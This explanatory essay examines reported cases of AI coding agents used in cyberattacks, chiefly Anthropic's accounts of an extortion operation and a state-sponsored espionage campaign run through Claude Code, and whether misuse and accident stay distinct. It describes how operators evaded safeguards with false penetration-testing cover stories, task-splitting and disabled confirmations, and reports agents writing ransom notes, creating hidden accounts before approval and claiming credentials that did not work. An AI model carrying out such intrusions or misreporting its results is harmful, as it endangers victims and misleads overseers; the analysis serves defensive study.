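# AI agents that carry out cyberattacks: the misuse cases AI developers have reported, and whether misuse and accident stay distinct

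## Coding agents, threat reports, and what misuse and accident mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can carry out tasks as well as explain them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack other people's computer systems. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal whose data-extortion scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30. In 2026, models that their developers were testing broke into real systems, though no malicious user had directed them to.

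People who study AI risk commonly sort harms by cause. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, and an accident is harm from an AI system that neither its user nor its developer intended. Suppose an agent logs in to a stranger's server with stolen credentials. This is misuse if a thief ordered the break-in, and an accident if the agent came across the password during a harmless job and used it as a shortcut. But if the thief named only a target and left the agent to find the passwords, test them and pick the servers, it is less clear whose act the login was. Something close to this happened in the espionage campaign, where, by Anthropic's account, the human operators approved the use of stolen credentials and the agent worked out which credentials opened which systems. The question is whether misuse and accident remain separate categories when a model, rather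 than a person, carries out the harmful steps.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer so that it can run commands, write and execute code, and continue over many steps without a person approving each one. Engineers call the connecting program the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which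 may take hundreds of tool requests.

Claude Code runs on the same kind of loop. Its documentation, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a programmer who asks it to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again. It can run any command its user could run from the same terminal. The same loop also works for tasks other than programming, such as sending a request to a server, reading the reply, and writing the next request based on it.

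Two other features matter in the attacks. One is the standing instruction file, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, which the harness loads at the start of every session. Programmers normally use it to note a project's conventions. In the extortion case, the operator (the person or group directing the agent) used it to store preferred attack methods and a cover story, a false account that makes an attack look authorised. The other is the sub-agent, a separate run of the model that receives one piece of a larger job, works with its own record of the conversation, and returns a summary. Sub-agents let an operator work on many targets at once. They can also leave each run of the model with little information about the whole job. The espionage group exploited this with a framework that cut the attacks into small technical tasks, each of which, Anthropic reports, looked legitimate in isolation.

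A user can also supervise the agent more closely. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In the default mode of recent versions, an automated filter instead reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can undo the agent's edits to files but not its actions on remote systems, where almost everything important in an intrusion happens.

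A chatbot that gives advice leaves all of this to a person, who has to understand the advice, type the commands and deal with any that fail. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) list what changes when the model acts. A filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it cannot recall an email or a payment that has already gone out. Harm can also build up over many steps, and each step changes the conditions under which the model chooses the next one. They add that a model's refusal to describe malicious software gives little protection if the same model will run a command that downloads it. In one test they cite, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed about half of a set of harmful tasks when it had tools, even though nobody had tried to trick it into complying.

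### The stages of an intrusion

Accounts of these attacks use a common vocabulary for the stages of a break-in. In reconnaissance, the attacker surveys the target from outside to learn which machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. The attacker then gains access by exploiting a flaw in that software, using a stolen password, or tricking an employee with a fraudulent message. In lateral movement, the attacker goes from the first machine to others inside the network, usually with more credentials collected on the way. In exfiltration, the attacker copies data out to a machine they control. The last stage is extortion, which spies generally skip. The attacker threatens to publish or sell the data unless the victim pays.

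Security teams record such steps in finer detail with MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing database of attackers' tactics and techniques. In *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's staff mapped a year of banned accounts onto the database and found no entry for a model that links the stages of an attack together and chooses the next step with little human input. An analyst can therefore log every technique in an attack correctly without recording whether a person or a model chose them.

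### How developers produce threat reports

Most of what the public knows about such attacks comes from threat-intelligence disclosures, in which developers describe how people abused their models, based on their own usage records and investigations. At Anthropic, a Threat Intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts, bans them, passes technical details to partners and authorities, and later writes up some of the cases. It gives the groups it finds "GTG" (Generative Threat Group) numbers. GTG-2002 is the extortionist of 2025, and GTG-1002 is the espionage group.

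This loop lets a developer see much of what happens in an attack. The model normally runs on the developer's servers, so every request passes through them. The replies from the victim's machines do too, because the harness returns the output of each command to the model. An investigator can often read the operator's requests and cover story, the commands the model issued, and their output. But OpenAI does not keep the data of customers who have opted into zero data retention, so an investigator would later find little of their sessions to read. Bolin also notes that a user can connect the Codex harness to any compatible model server, and OpenAI has no record of what the model did in a session that runs on someone else's server.

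A developer can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic states in the espionage report that it can see only the use of Claude, and it inferred how much of the work the agent did alone from the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second at the peak. That pace is good evidence that no person was typing the commands, but weaker evidence for any exact share of the work, because the records do not include what the operators did by hand or with other software. The developer also cannot independently inspect the victims' systems, and the model's own statements in the logs are an uncertain guide to them, since Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

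OpenAI's investigators face the same difficulty with what users tell ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-scam network that appeared to be taking in thousands of dollars a day, but the main evidence was the scammers' own messages to ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify the sums. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI's records would have ended there if the same user had not later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

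Those status reports also mentioned AI models that the Chinese operators ran on their own machines. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) had called developers' disclosures of misuse a "brief window" and predicted that within a year attackers would run their models locally, where developers could not see them. His timing was too pessimistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September of that year, still describes suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals using the company's hosted models, though it cannot count those who had stopped using them.

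The published record is also selective. Anthropic warns in the September report that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. The mapping exercise covered 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, chosen because their files held enough detail to analyse. Developers can report only the abuse that someone notices. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that are innocent or abusive depending on their context, and an operator who keeps to such requests is presumably harder to catch. A published case can therefore show that something is possible, and often how it was done, but not how common it is. Anthropic said in both 2025 reports that its cases probably reflect patterns across all the leading models, but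 it was extrapolating from its own records.

A subtler bias affects the categories themselves. A team that looks for malicious customers will find misuse. If an agent breaks into a system for a user who meant no harm, the case has to be discovered some other way, and it is then called something other than misuse.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

AI risks were already usually divided into misuse and accident when Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Misuse risks "entail the possibility that people use AI in an unethical manner", and the clearest cases involve malice. Accident risks involve "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways", such as a self-driving car crashing because it misread its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division leaves out a third source of harm, which they called structural. Technology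 can change people's circumstances and incentives in ways that lead to harm, even if nobody misuses it and every system works as designed. For instance, if AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, states may feel pressure to break into each other's networks first.

They suggested telling the perspectives apart by asking whose behaviour would have to change. For misuse, it would be a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, and for accidents, an engineer's patience, competence or caution. A risk is structural when changing any one party's behaviour would not affect it much.

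Six years later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper keeps misuse and structural risk as categories but replaces accident with misalignment and mistakes. Under its definitions, misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", a condition absent from the 2019 essay. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is a harmful output that the user neither asked for nor intended, and whose consequences the system did not know about. The paper separates these categories because the defences against a hostile user differ from those against a hostile model, and ordinary safety engineering deals with most mistakes.

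Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. They count a system's behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the model or its training that the system could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put the factor into words; it is enough that researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. In their example, a system tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. They class this as a mistake rather than misalignment.

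Under these definitions, how the login with stolen credentials is classified depends on what information the model had. For the agent with the harmless job, the login was a mistake if nothing in its instructions or surroundings indicated that the server belonged to someone else. It was misalignment if there were such signs and the model went ahead because its training had rewarded finishing the task. In 2019, both would have been classified as accidents.

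A malicious operator may use a cover story to hide the fact that makes the login harmful, which is that the owner never consented, much as the user in the example left out the funeral. The case is still misuse, because a mistake requires a user who did not intend the harm. But the agent may see evidence that the cover story is false. The extortionist's agent also wrote ransom notes, which no security test calls for, so the material in its own sessions contradicted what the operator had told it. On the wide reading of "knowingly", that behaviour could count as misalignment as well as misuse. Shah and colleagues allow for this overlap, writing that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and that many real scenarios will mix them.

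The older definitions of misuse and accident leave less room for such a mixture because they assume that the responsible agent is human. In the 2019 definition of misuse, people act, using AI as a tool. In the accident case, the self-driving car operates by itself, but it malfunctions, and the party whose conduct needs to change is an engineer. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe write of the single "agent" on whom each perspective centres, they mean a human in both cases. The DeepMind definitions drop half of this assumption by allowing that the AI may itself be the adversary. They keep the other half in the summary definition of misuse, where the user "instructs the AI system to take actions", as though the user had already decided which actions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar premise in regulation, which tends to treat an AI system as a fixed product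 that affects the world only through its human users.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that when people talk about misuse and accident, they consider only the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. This works well enough for a tool, because the last step usually shows which of the two happened. With a coding agent, the last step is always a command from the model, whether a thief, a careless tester or no one wanted the result. Li and colleagues therefore sort certain harmful tool actions, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, by root cause rather than surface behaviour. To classify a login with stolen credentials by root cause, an investigator needs to know what the operator wanted, what the operator told the model, and which steps the model chose.

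## The 2025 extortion operation run through a coding agent

Anthropic reported that the operator, GTG-2002, copied organisations' files and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypt the files and sell the key instead. GTG-2002 mostly demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a few higher demands. Anthropic counted at least 17 targeted organisations over about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defence contractor.

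Some of the 17 organisations may have lost nothing, because the full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" them, and in the online summary Anthropic (2025) wrote that the operator "targeted" them. Gizmodo's *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* puts the length of the operation at over three months, so the month may be only its busiest period. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said the operator appeared to be one person outside the United States. Nobody has said publicly how many victims paid.

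Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", a term the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026) defines vibe coding as building software by telling a model what to build, without looking at the code. In June, before Anthropic's report, LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) took the term "vibe hacking" from the Wired writer Matthew Gault and applied it to AI-assisted attacks in general. Anthropic uses it only for attacks in which a coding agent itself carries out operations on the victim's network. The name is slightly misleading here because it suggests an operator who makes a brief request and pays no further attention, while GTG-2002 wrote the agent a detailed guide.

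### The five phases

Anthropic divides the operation into five phases and summarises the AI's role in each. It does not summarise the operator's role, which readers have to piece together from scattered remarks. The most useful remarks are in a video interview with Klein and another investigator, Alex Moix, which Anthropic released in August 2025. Hugging Face hosts a partial transcript.

The first phase was reconnaissance. The agent scanned thousands of VPN gateways, the entry points through which staff connect to an organisation's network from outside. It wrote programs to repeat the scan and sorted the results by country and technology. One of the investigators said in the interview that the operator went after organisations with a certain type of VPN, whatever their line of business, and might already have had passwords for it or expected to guess them.

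In the second phase, the agent worked inside the networks. It located the most important machines, such as databases and the servers that control logins, and extracted several sets of credentials. The operator seems to have supplied some of the initial access, since Anthropic wrote in November that the intrusions had begun with compromised VPNs. Moix said that after that point it was "as if Claude was on keyboard", and that the operator "would gently nudge Claude in certain ways". The report's summary describes a more modest role for the AI in this phase, mentioning "guidance" for gaining higher privileges and moving through the network, which suggests that a person was doing the moving. Both descriptions may be true of different moments, but Anthropic doesn't say how often each applied.

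The third phase, malware development, looks most like ordinary programming help. The agent altered an existing tool so antivirus software would not recognise it, and wrote a replacement from scratch. When the first attempts to avoid detection failed, it supplied other methods. The operator's role is clearer here, because Anthropic writes that the operator specifically used Claude to make malicious programs look like legitimate Microsoft software.

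In the fourth phase the agent copied out data and sorted it by its value for extortion or sale. The data included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and, from the defence contractor, documents covered by US arms-export rules. Moix gave the example of a church, where the agent searched the network for the computers of administrators and financial staff, collected anything that might be sensitive, and picked out the list of donors. Moix said the operator then asked Claude to analyse the data and develop an extortion scheme.

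In the fifth phase, extortion, the agent wrote each victim a separate ransom note that quoted the organisation's financial figures and number of employees and made threats based on its industry's regulations. The notes gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew if the victim delayed, and appeared on the victims' screens at startup. The agent also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared ways of making money from the stolen data. Anthropic does not say who answered the victims or collected any payments.

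### Instructions, means and terms

The agent's work in these phases included three kinds of act. The first is carrying out an instruction, such as writing a disguised version of a program when an operator asks for one. The second is choosing how to reach a goal someone else has set, such as how to enter a network or which data to take. The third is choosing the goal or terms, such as the operation's purpose, how much to demand and what to threaten. Anthropic attributes all three kinds to the model, but the evidence for them is uneven.

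When the agent seemed to act on its own initiative, it was probably sometimes following instructions. One of the investigators said that when Claude Code had finished with one victim it "would roll on to the next target". But in a session summary that Anthropic reconstructed, the operator asks it to move to the next victim. The agent's persistence has a similar explanation, since the operator's guide, according to Moix, told Claude to use whatever knowledge it had and try everything until it succeeded.

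There is better evidence that the agent chose how to pursue the operator's goals. Anthropic describes the operator's instruction file as "simply a preferential guide" and credits the agent with working out how best to penetrate networks and which data to take. In the church's case, the operator wanted sensitive material, and the agent identified donor information as sensitive. The published account doesn't say that anyone told Claude to look for donors.

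The operator had also given up the usual chance to check such choices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that users can set Claude Code to approve its own actions automatically, and according to the reconstructed summary, the operator had "disabled confirmations". If that is accurate, the operator deliberately let Claude choose the means. Anthropic similarly writes that Claude "was allowed to make" tactical and strategic decisions.

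Anthropic's examples of "strategic" decisions are how to get in, which data to take and how to word the demands. These are all choices of means, though the word usually covers a campaign's purpose. By Moix's account, the operator set the purpose by asking for an extortion scheme. The model estimated what the data would sell for on criminal markets, read the victim's finances, and recommended a sum to demand. It also suggested what to threaten. For the church, the threat was to reveal who had donated and how much.

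In writing the profit plans, the model came closest to choosing the operation's goals. Anthropic's reconstructed example compares blackmailing the organisation, selling its data, blackmailing individual donors, and a layered approach that tries one option and falls back on another. It estimates revenues and recommends a strategy, which in a criminal gang would be work for someone senior. But a plan with several options still leaves the decision to the reader. Anthropic does not say how often the operator took the recommendation or changed a figure, so the evidence shows that the model proposed ransoms but not whether it set them.

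Anthropic's descriptions of the operator's role also changed. In August, Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations", whereas they intervened much less in the espionage campaign. The statements are compatible if "end-to-end" means that the agent worked at every stage, from the first scan to the ransom note. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase more strictly, for attacks without human involvement, and found in February 2026 that no one had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying one out in the real world. Anthropic may also have changed its emphasis because the extortion case was new in August, and by November it had a more autonomous case to present.

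Outside readers had little evidence to settle the matter. Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, called the case "scary" and a significant improvement on what had been possible a few years before. One commenter replied that AI companies often oversell their agents, and that the account was vague about what this one had done. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because Anthropic published no command logs and no count of the operator's messages, either of which would show how much the operator directed the agent. The interview is more specific than the report and supports the central claim that the agent did most of the hands-on work, but it comes from the same investigators.

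### What the model was told

In every session, the instruction file gave the agent a reason to think the work was legitimate. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the operator claims to be an authorised security tester for companies with support contracts and asks for replies in Russian. The file then gives attack methods, a checklist for new networks, and reminders to work stealthily and leave few files behind. Stealth would not by itself have shown that the claim was false, because legitimate testers sometimes try to avoid notice too.

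Two of the reconstructed session summaries, however, include extortion among the user's aims. A coding agent typically writes such a summary when a session grows too long to keep in full, then continues from it. In one, the user's "primary request and intent" is to breach corporate systems, turn the access into money through digital currency or the black market, and set up anonymous channels for extortion. Another describes the main task as a security assessment of a government financial institution, but gives the ultimate goal as demonstrating complete compromise "for extortion purposes". The cover story also appears in the reconstructed ransom note, which promises a security assessment to a victim who pays.

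Anthropic labels all these examples "simulated". Captions in the online summary say that its threat-intelligence team created the ransom guidance and the ransom note for research and demonstration, and that it created the note after analysing files from the real operation. The examples are therefore evidence of what the investigators thought the sessions contained, not transcripts. If the model's real summaries resembled the simulated ones, the model kept working from its own written statement of a criminal aim, and it would be hard to treat it as simply deceived.

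This means no argument can rest on the exact wording. Some lines are clearly the investigators' own descriptions, such as a bracketed note that the actor "sought financial gain through illicit means". A reader cannot tell whether the operator typed the word "extortion", the model inferred it from the requests, or Anthropic's staff chose it for the illustration. The order of events is also missing, so the criminal aim may have appeared before the first break-in or only after the data was stolen. The cover story and the stated aim may come from different sessions. The examples also don't show whether Claude ever refused or raised a doubt.

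Even without the simulated text, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the operator had disclosed the criminal purpose to Claude by the last phase of an attack. Anthropic states directly that Claude wrote the ransom notes and profit plans, and Moix adds that the operator asked for an extortion scheme. What the operator had told Claude when it first entered a victim's network is unknown, and a false claim of permission would have mattered most at that point.

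The sequence of victims reduces this uncertainty somewhat. If the agent moved from one victim to the next within a session, or had a summary of the previous attack, it had already written a ransom note when it began the later break-ins. Only the first victim in such a chain could have been attacked when the agent had nothing but the cover story to go on. The investigators' description of Claude iterating through victims makes this plausible, but they did not say how much of the record carried over from one victim to the next.

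### The other cases in the August report

In most of the report's other cases, a person acted and the model helped. North Korean operatives, for example, used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at US companies, and their salaries help fund the country's weapons programmes. About 80 per cent of their use was consistent with having a job. They pasted in tasks from their project managers and asked how to begin, and they asked about everyday English, such as what a muffin is. Anthropic concluded that they could not write basic code or communicate professionally without the model. The operatives still applied for the jobs, dealt with colleagues and handed in the work themselves.

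In the ransomware case, a seller in the United Kingdom, designated GTG-5004, offered kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to implement the encryption or evasion techniques without Claude. The investigators said in the interview that Claude refused many of the requests before the seller obtained the code. The seller then still had to find a buyer, and the buyer had to decide to attack someone.

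Both cases show that depending on a model for skill is different from delegating action to it. The North Korean workers may have depended on Claude more heavily than the extortionist did. GTG-2002 could at least supply a detailed list of attack methods, and Klein described the case as an example of what a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone. GTG-2002 stood out for how much of the attack it left to the agent.

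The range of techniques an attacker uses a model for is also a poor guide to how much of the attack was delegated to it. A Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK over nine months, but Anthropic describes the model's role as technical adviser, code developer and analyst. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* combines the extortion, the North Korean fraud and the ransomware sales into one entry, which obscures whether the model or a person acted in each case.

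Later figures suggest that attackers still rarely handed the intrusion itself to a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that 80 per cent of the 832 accounts it examined had misused Claude Code, but only 54 accounts had used a model to move through a victim's network. Most used a model earlier in an attack, for instance to write malicious software.

### Anthropic's response

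Anthropic says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It began developing a classifier (an automated screening tool) specifically for this kind of activity, and added another detection method to its standard enforcement. It also gave technical indicators to partners and authorities. The investigators explained that such indicators include the internet and email addresses an attacker has used, so that other companies can look for the same person on their own services.

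These measures target the customer and the traffic. Anthropic did not announce that it had retrained the model to stop when a supposed security test turned into a ransom demand, though the investigators described the model's training as the first of several layers of defence. The company responded to the case as misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, which depends on whose behaviour would have to change.

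The investigators argued against a general ban on hacking requests because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. They had seen people who appeared to be web developers find a strange file on a server and ask Claude what it was, and Claude would identify the malware and help them remove it. Testers who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission also need a model that will probe systems, and GTG-2002 used its cover story to take advantage of that allowance.

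The agent's speed was another difficulty. According to the investigators, it could break in, find the data and copy it out before a person had time to review an alert. A ban that follows a human investigation comes too late to stop the current attack, though it can prevent the next one. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that blocked prohibited activity, such as mass data theft, as soon as it was requested. Security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack can apply to a verification programme to continue that work.

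## The 2025 espionage campaign and the objections to its report

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after publishing the extortion case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and traced it to a different group, which it named GTG-1002. The group had used the agent to target roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* reports four. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

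Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified about the campaign under oath in December, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system flagged the activity, and investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them.

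The extortionist had steered Claude with an instruction file and a running conversation. GTG-1002 instead put its own software, which Anthropic calls the framework, between its operators and the agent. The framework sent tasks to sessions of Claude Code, collected the results and used them to set the next tasks. It also connected the agent to ordinary security programs such as network scanners and password crackers. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said an operator would enter a target and click a button. People had to build the framework first, which Klein called the hardest part of the system.

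### Six phases and a few approvals

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people did nearly all the work, choosing a target and entering it into the framework. In the second, Claude surveyed the target's systems, often working on several organisations at once and keeping a separate record for each. It then sent the operators a list of its findings. According to Klein, Claude started looking for a way in only after a person had reviewed the list.

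In the third phase, Claude searched for a way into the network. In Anthropic's worked example, it found a flaw in a server, researched how to exploit it, wrote and tested the code, and reported to the operator. After the operator read the report and approved, Claude used the code to enter the network. In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and certificates from the systems it could reach and tried them on others. In the fifth, it searched databases, extracted their contents and sorted them by intelligence value.

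Anthropic lists documentation as the sixth phase, though it ran alongside the others. Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of the attack, so that one operator could take over from another or resume after a break. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks for longer operations.

Graham said the agent needed a person's approval at three points: before it moved from surveying a target to breaking in, before it used stolen credentials, and for the final decision about which data to take. In its summary of the case, Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

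Some harmful acts came before these approvals. In the worked example of the break-in, Claude had already tested its code against the target and received a response by the time the operator approved "exploitation". In a second example, about a database, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted scrambled passwords, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. Anthropic shows the operator reviewing the findings and approving "final exfiltration targets" only after these steps. The download may have been preparation for the theft. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the technique database's entry on the case, classifies it as gathering files in one place before taking them out. But Claude had created the hidden account before the operator's final approval, and Anthropic lists no separate approval for it.

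The full report is also inconsistent about credentials. In one passage, the operators authorise using them to move through the network. In another, the operators only review the credentials and authorise access to "particularly sensitive systems", which would mean Claude made most of the logins without specific approval. On either reading, a person approved a stage of the attack and the model chose the actions within it. The case is misuse because the operators wanted the break-ins, but their approvals do not mean that a person chose each harmful step.

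### What 80 to 90 per cent measures

The best-known claim in the report is that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. Anthropic estimates the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". It cites the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not show a calculation. It adds that Claude took in far more data during the sessions than it produced as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

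Anthropic's summary originally gave the peak request rate as "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is lower by a factor of at least several hundred. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to type, but it does not show how closely anyone supervised the agents.

The accounts also differ on what the percentage measures. In the full report it is a share of "tactical work", and in the summary it is a share of "the campaign". Building the framework, for example, was surely part of the campaign, but it was not tactical work. Graham told the House in his oral statement that the group had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work that previously required humans. In his written statement, he said that Claude had automated that proportion of the campaign's "tasks", and that in the rest people reviewed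 Claude's output and directed it.

The two worked examples allow a rough check, because Anthropic lists the steps that Claude and the operator took and gives a range of times for each. The human share is the operator's time divided by the combined time of the operator and Claude. It is lowest if the operator took the shortest time in the range and Claude took the longest, and highest in the opposite case.

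| Worked example | Agent's time | Operator's time | Human share of time | Steps listed (agent / operator) | Human share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14.3% | 14 / 2 | 12.5% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14.3% | 9 / 2 | 18.2% |

Humans therefore accounted for between about 1 and 14 per cent of the time. The ends of that range are unlikely, since they pair the shortest human review with the longest agent run, or the longest review with the shortest run. If longer reviews went with longer runs, the human share was about 3 to 5 per cent. Measured by time, the agent probably did more than 90 per cent of the work in these examples.

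Counting steps gives a different answer. The operator took 2 of the 16 steps in one example and 2 of the 11 in the other, so the agent's share was about 88 per cent in the first and 82 per cent in the second. Both figures fall within Anthropic's range and fit Graham's description of that range as a share of tasks. Anthropic may have made a similar count across the whole campaign, but it has not said so.

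A count of steps depends on how finely someone divides the work. Anthropic groups the 14 agent steps in the first example under five headings. Counting those headings instead would raise the operator's share to 2 in 7, or 29 per cent. Counting every request to the model would lower it to well below 1 per cent, because the agent made thousands of requests and the operators made a handful of approvals. Similarly, the human share of hours depends on the model's speed. If a model did the same work in half the time, that share would almost double, even though the person's work had not changed.

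Decisions are harder to count. People chose the targets and gave all the approvals that Anthropic describes. Claude chose which flaw to pursue, which credentials to try on which system and which data counted as proprietary, and nobody has published a count of those choices. People set the aims of this campaign, and Claude's many choices were about how to achieve them, whereas in the extortion case it was unclear how far the model had influenced the operation's aims.

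Anthropic has also estimated how many people the agent replaced. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham gave the House a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. If only the operator remained, the group saved the labour of ten out of eleven people, or 91 per cent. That is close to the headline figure, but it measures the saving in staff, and conventional software can also reduce the number of people needed for a job.

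Outside experts mostly disputed how independent the number made the AI seem. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model", closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but thought it was probably overstated. The House Committee on Homeland Security described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the heading of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), whereas Anthropic had called it "AI-orchestrated".

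Klein's description was close to theirs. He told CyberScoop that the attack was the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but that it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Mitrokotsa's description is compatible with the AI doing 80 or even 95 per cent of the work, because a person can do very little of it and still decide whether each stage goes ahead.

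### How much of the attack the model could see

According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 deceived Claude into taking part. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. They also divided the attacks into small technical jobs that looked harmless individually. Graham added that the group had spread the work over many accounts, with separate instances of Claude handling parts of the attacks on different targets. Klein told VentureBeat that the attack pattern emerged "only in aggregate".

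Anthropic concludes that Claude carried out its tasks "without access to the broader malicious context". But Anthropic also writes in the full report that Claude "maintained persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", recorded the complete progress of the attacks, and judged what stolen data would be worth to an intelligence service. All of this seems to require a fairly broad view of the operation.

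The division between the framework and the sub-agents might explain it. In one passage Anthropic describes Claude as an "execution engine", while the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked the attack, managed the moves between phases and combined the results. If that logic was ordinary program code, each run of the model needed only the information for its own piece of the attack. The context that lasted for days could have been notes that the framework stored and fed, a little at a time, into new sessions.

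But Anthropic also writes that the framework "used Claude as an orchestration system" that broke complex attacks into tasks for sub-agents, and its executive summary describes instances of Claude Code working as "orchestrators and agents". If so, some instances of the model saw the attack before dividing it into harmless-looking tasks. According to the shorter summary, the attackers broke the work down themselves. Anthropic published neither the framework's code nor any orchestrating sessions, so outsiders cannot tell which description is right, or whether each is right for part of the system.

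The explanation therefore works for a sub-agent that only had to check whether a password opened a database, but not for a run that directed the sub-agents, if there was such a run. It is also doubtful for Anthropic's database example, which lists nine steps from the login to the summary report, because a run that carried out all nine would have seen much more than a password check. Authorised testers sometimes extract scrambled passwords or show that an intruder could keep access. They have less reason to rank a company's proprietary information by intelligence value, since a test only has to show that an intruder could reach it.

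Even a run with access to the complete technical record could have lacked the most important fact, that the systems' owners had not agreed to the testing. The record would reveal this only if something in it contradicted the cover story. Anthropic's two statements can both be true if "operational context" means the history of the attack and "malicious context" means the purpose behind it. One clue to the purpose was the number of unrelated companies and government agencies that the same supposed testers were examining at once. Because each target had separate records, a run assigned to one target would not have had that clue.

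The campaign was misuse regardless of what Claude could see. Under the definitions of Shah and colleagues, it could also count as misalignment if Claude had signs that the cover story was false. The evidence that it had such signs is weaker than in the extortion case, because espionage doesn't require anything as revealing as a ransom note. The nearest equivalent is the sorting of data by intelligence value. VentureBeat writes that Claude "thought it was conducting security audits", but Anthropic's report contains no session in which Claude describes its situation. Even if it did, the description would be weak evidence of what drove Claude's actions.

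### False results inside a deliberate attack

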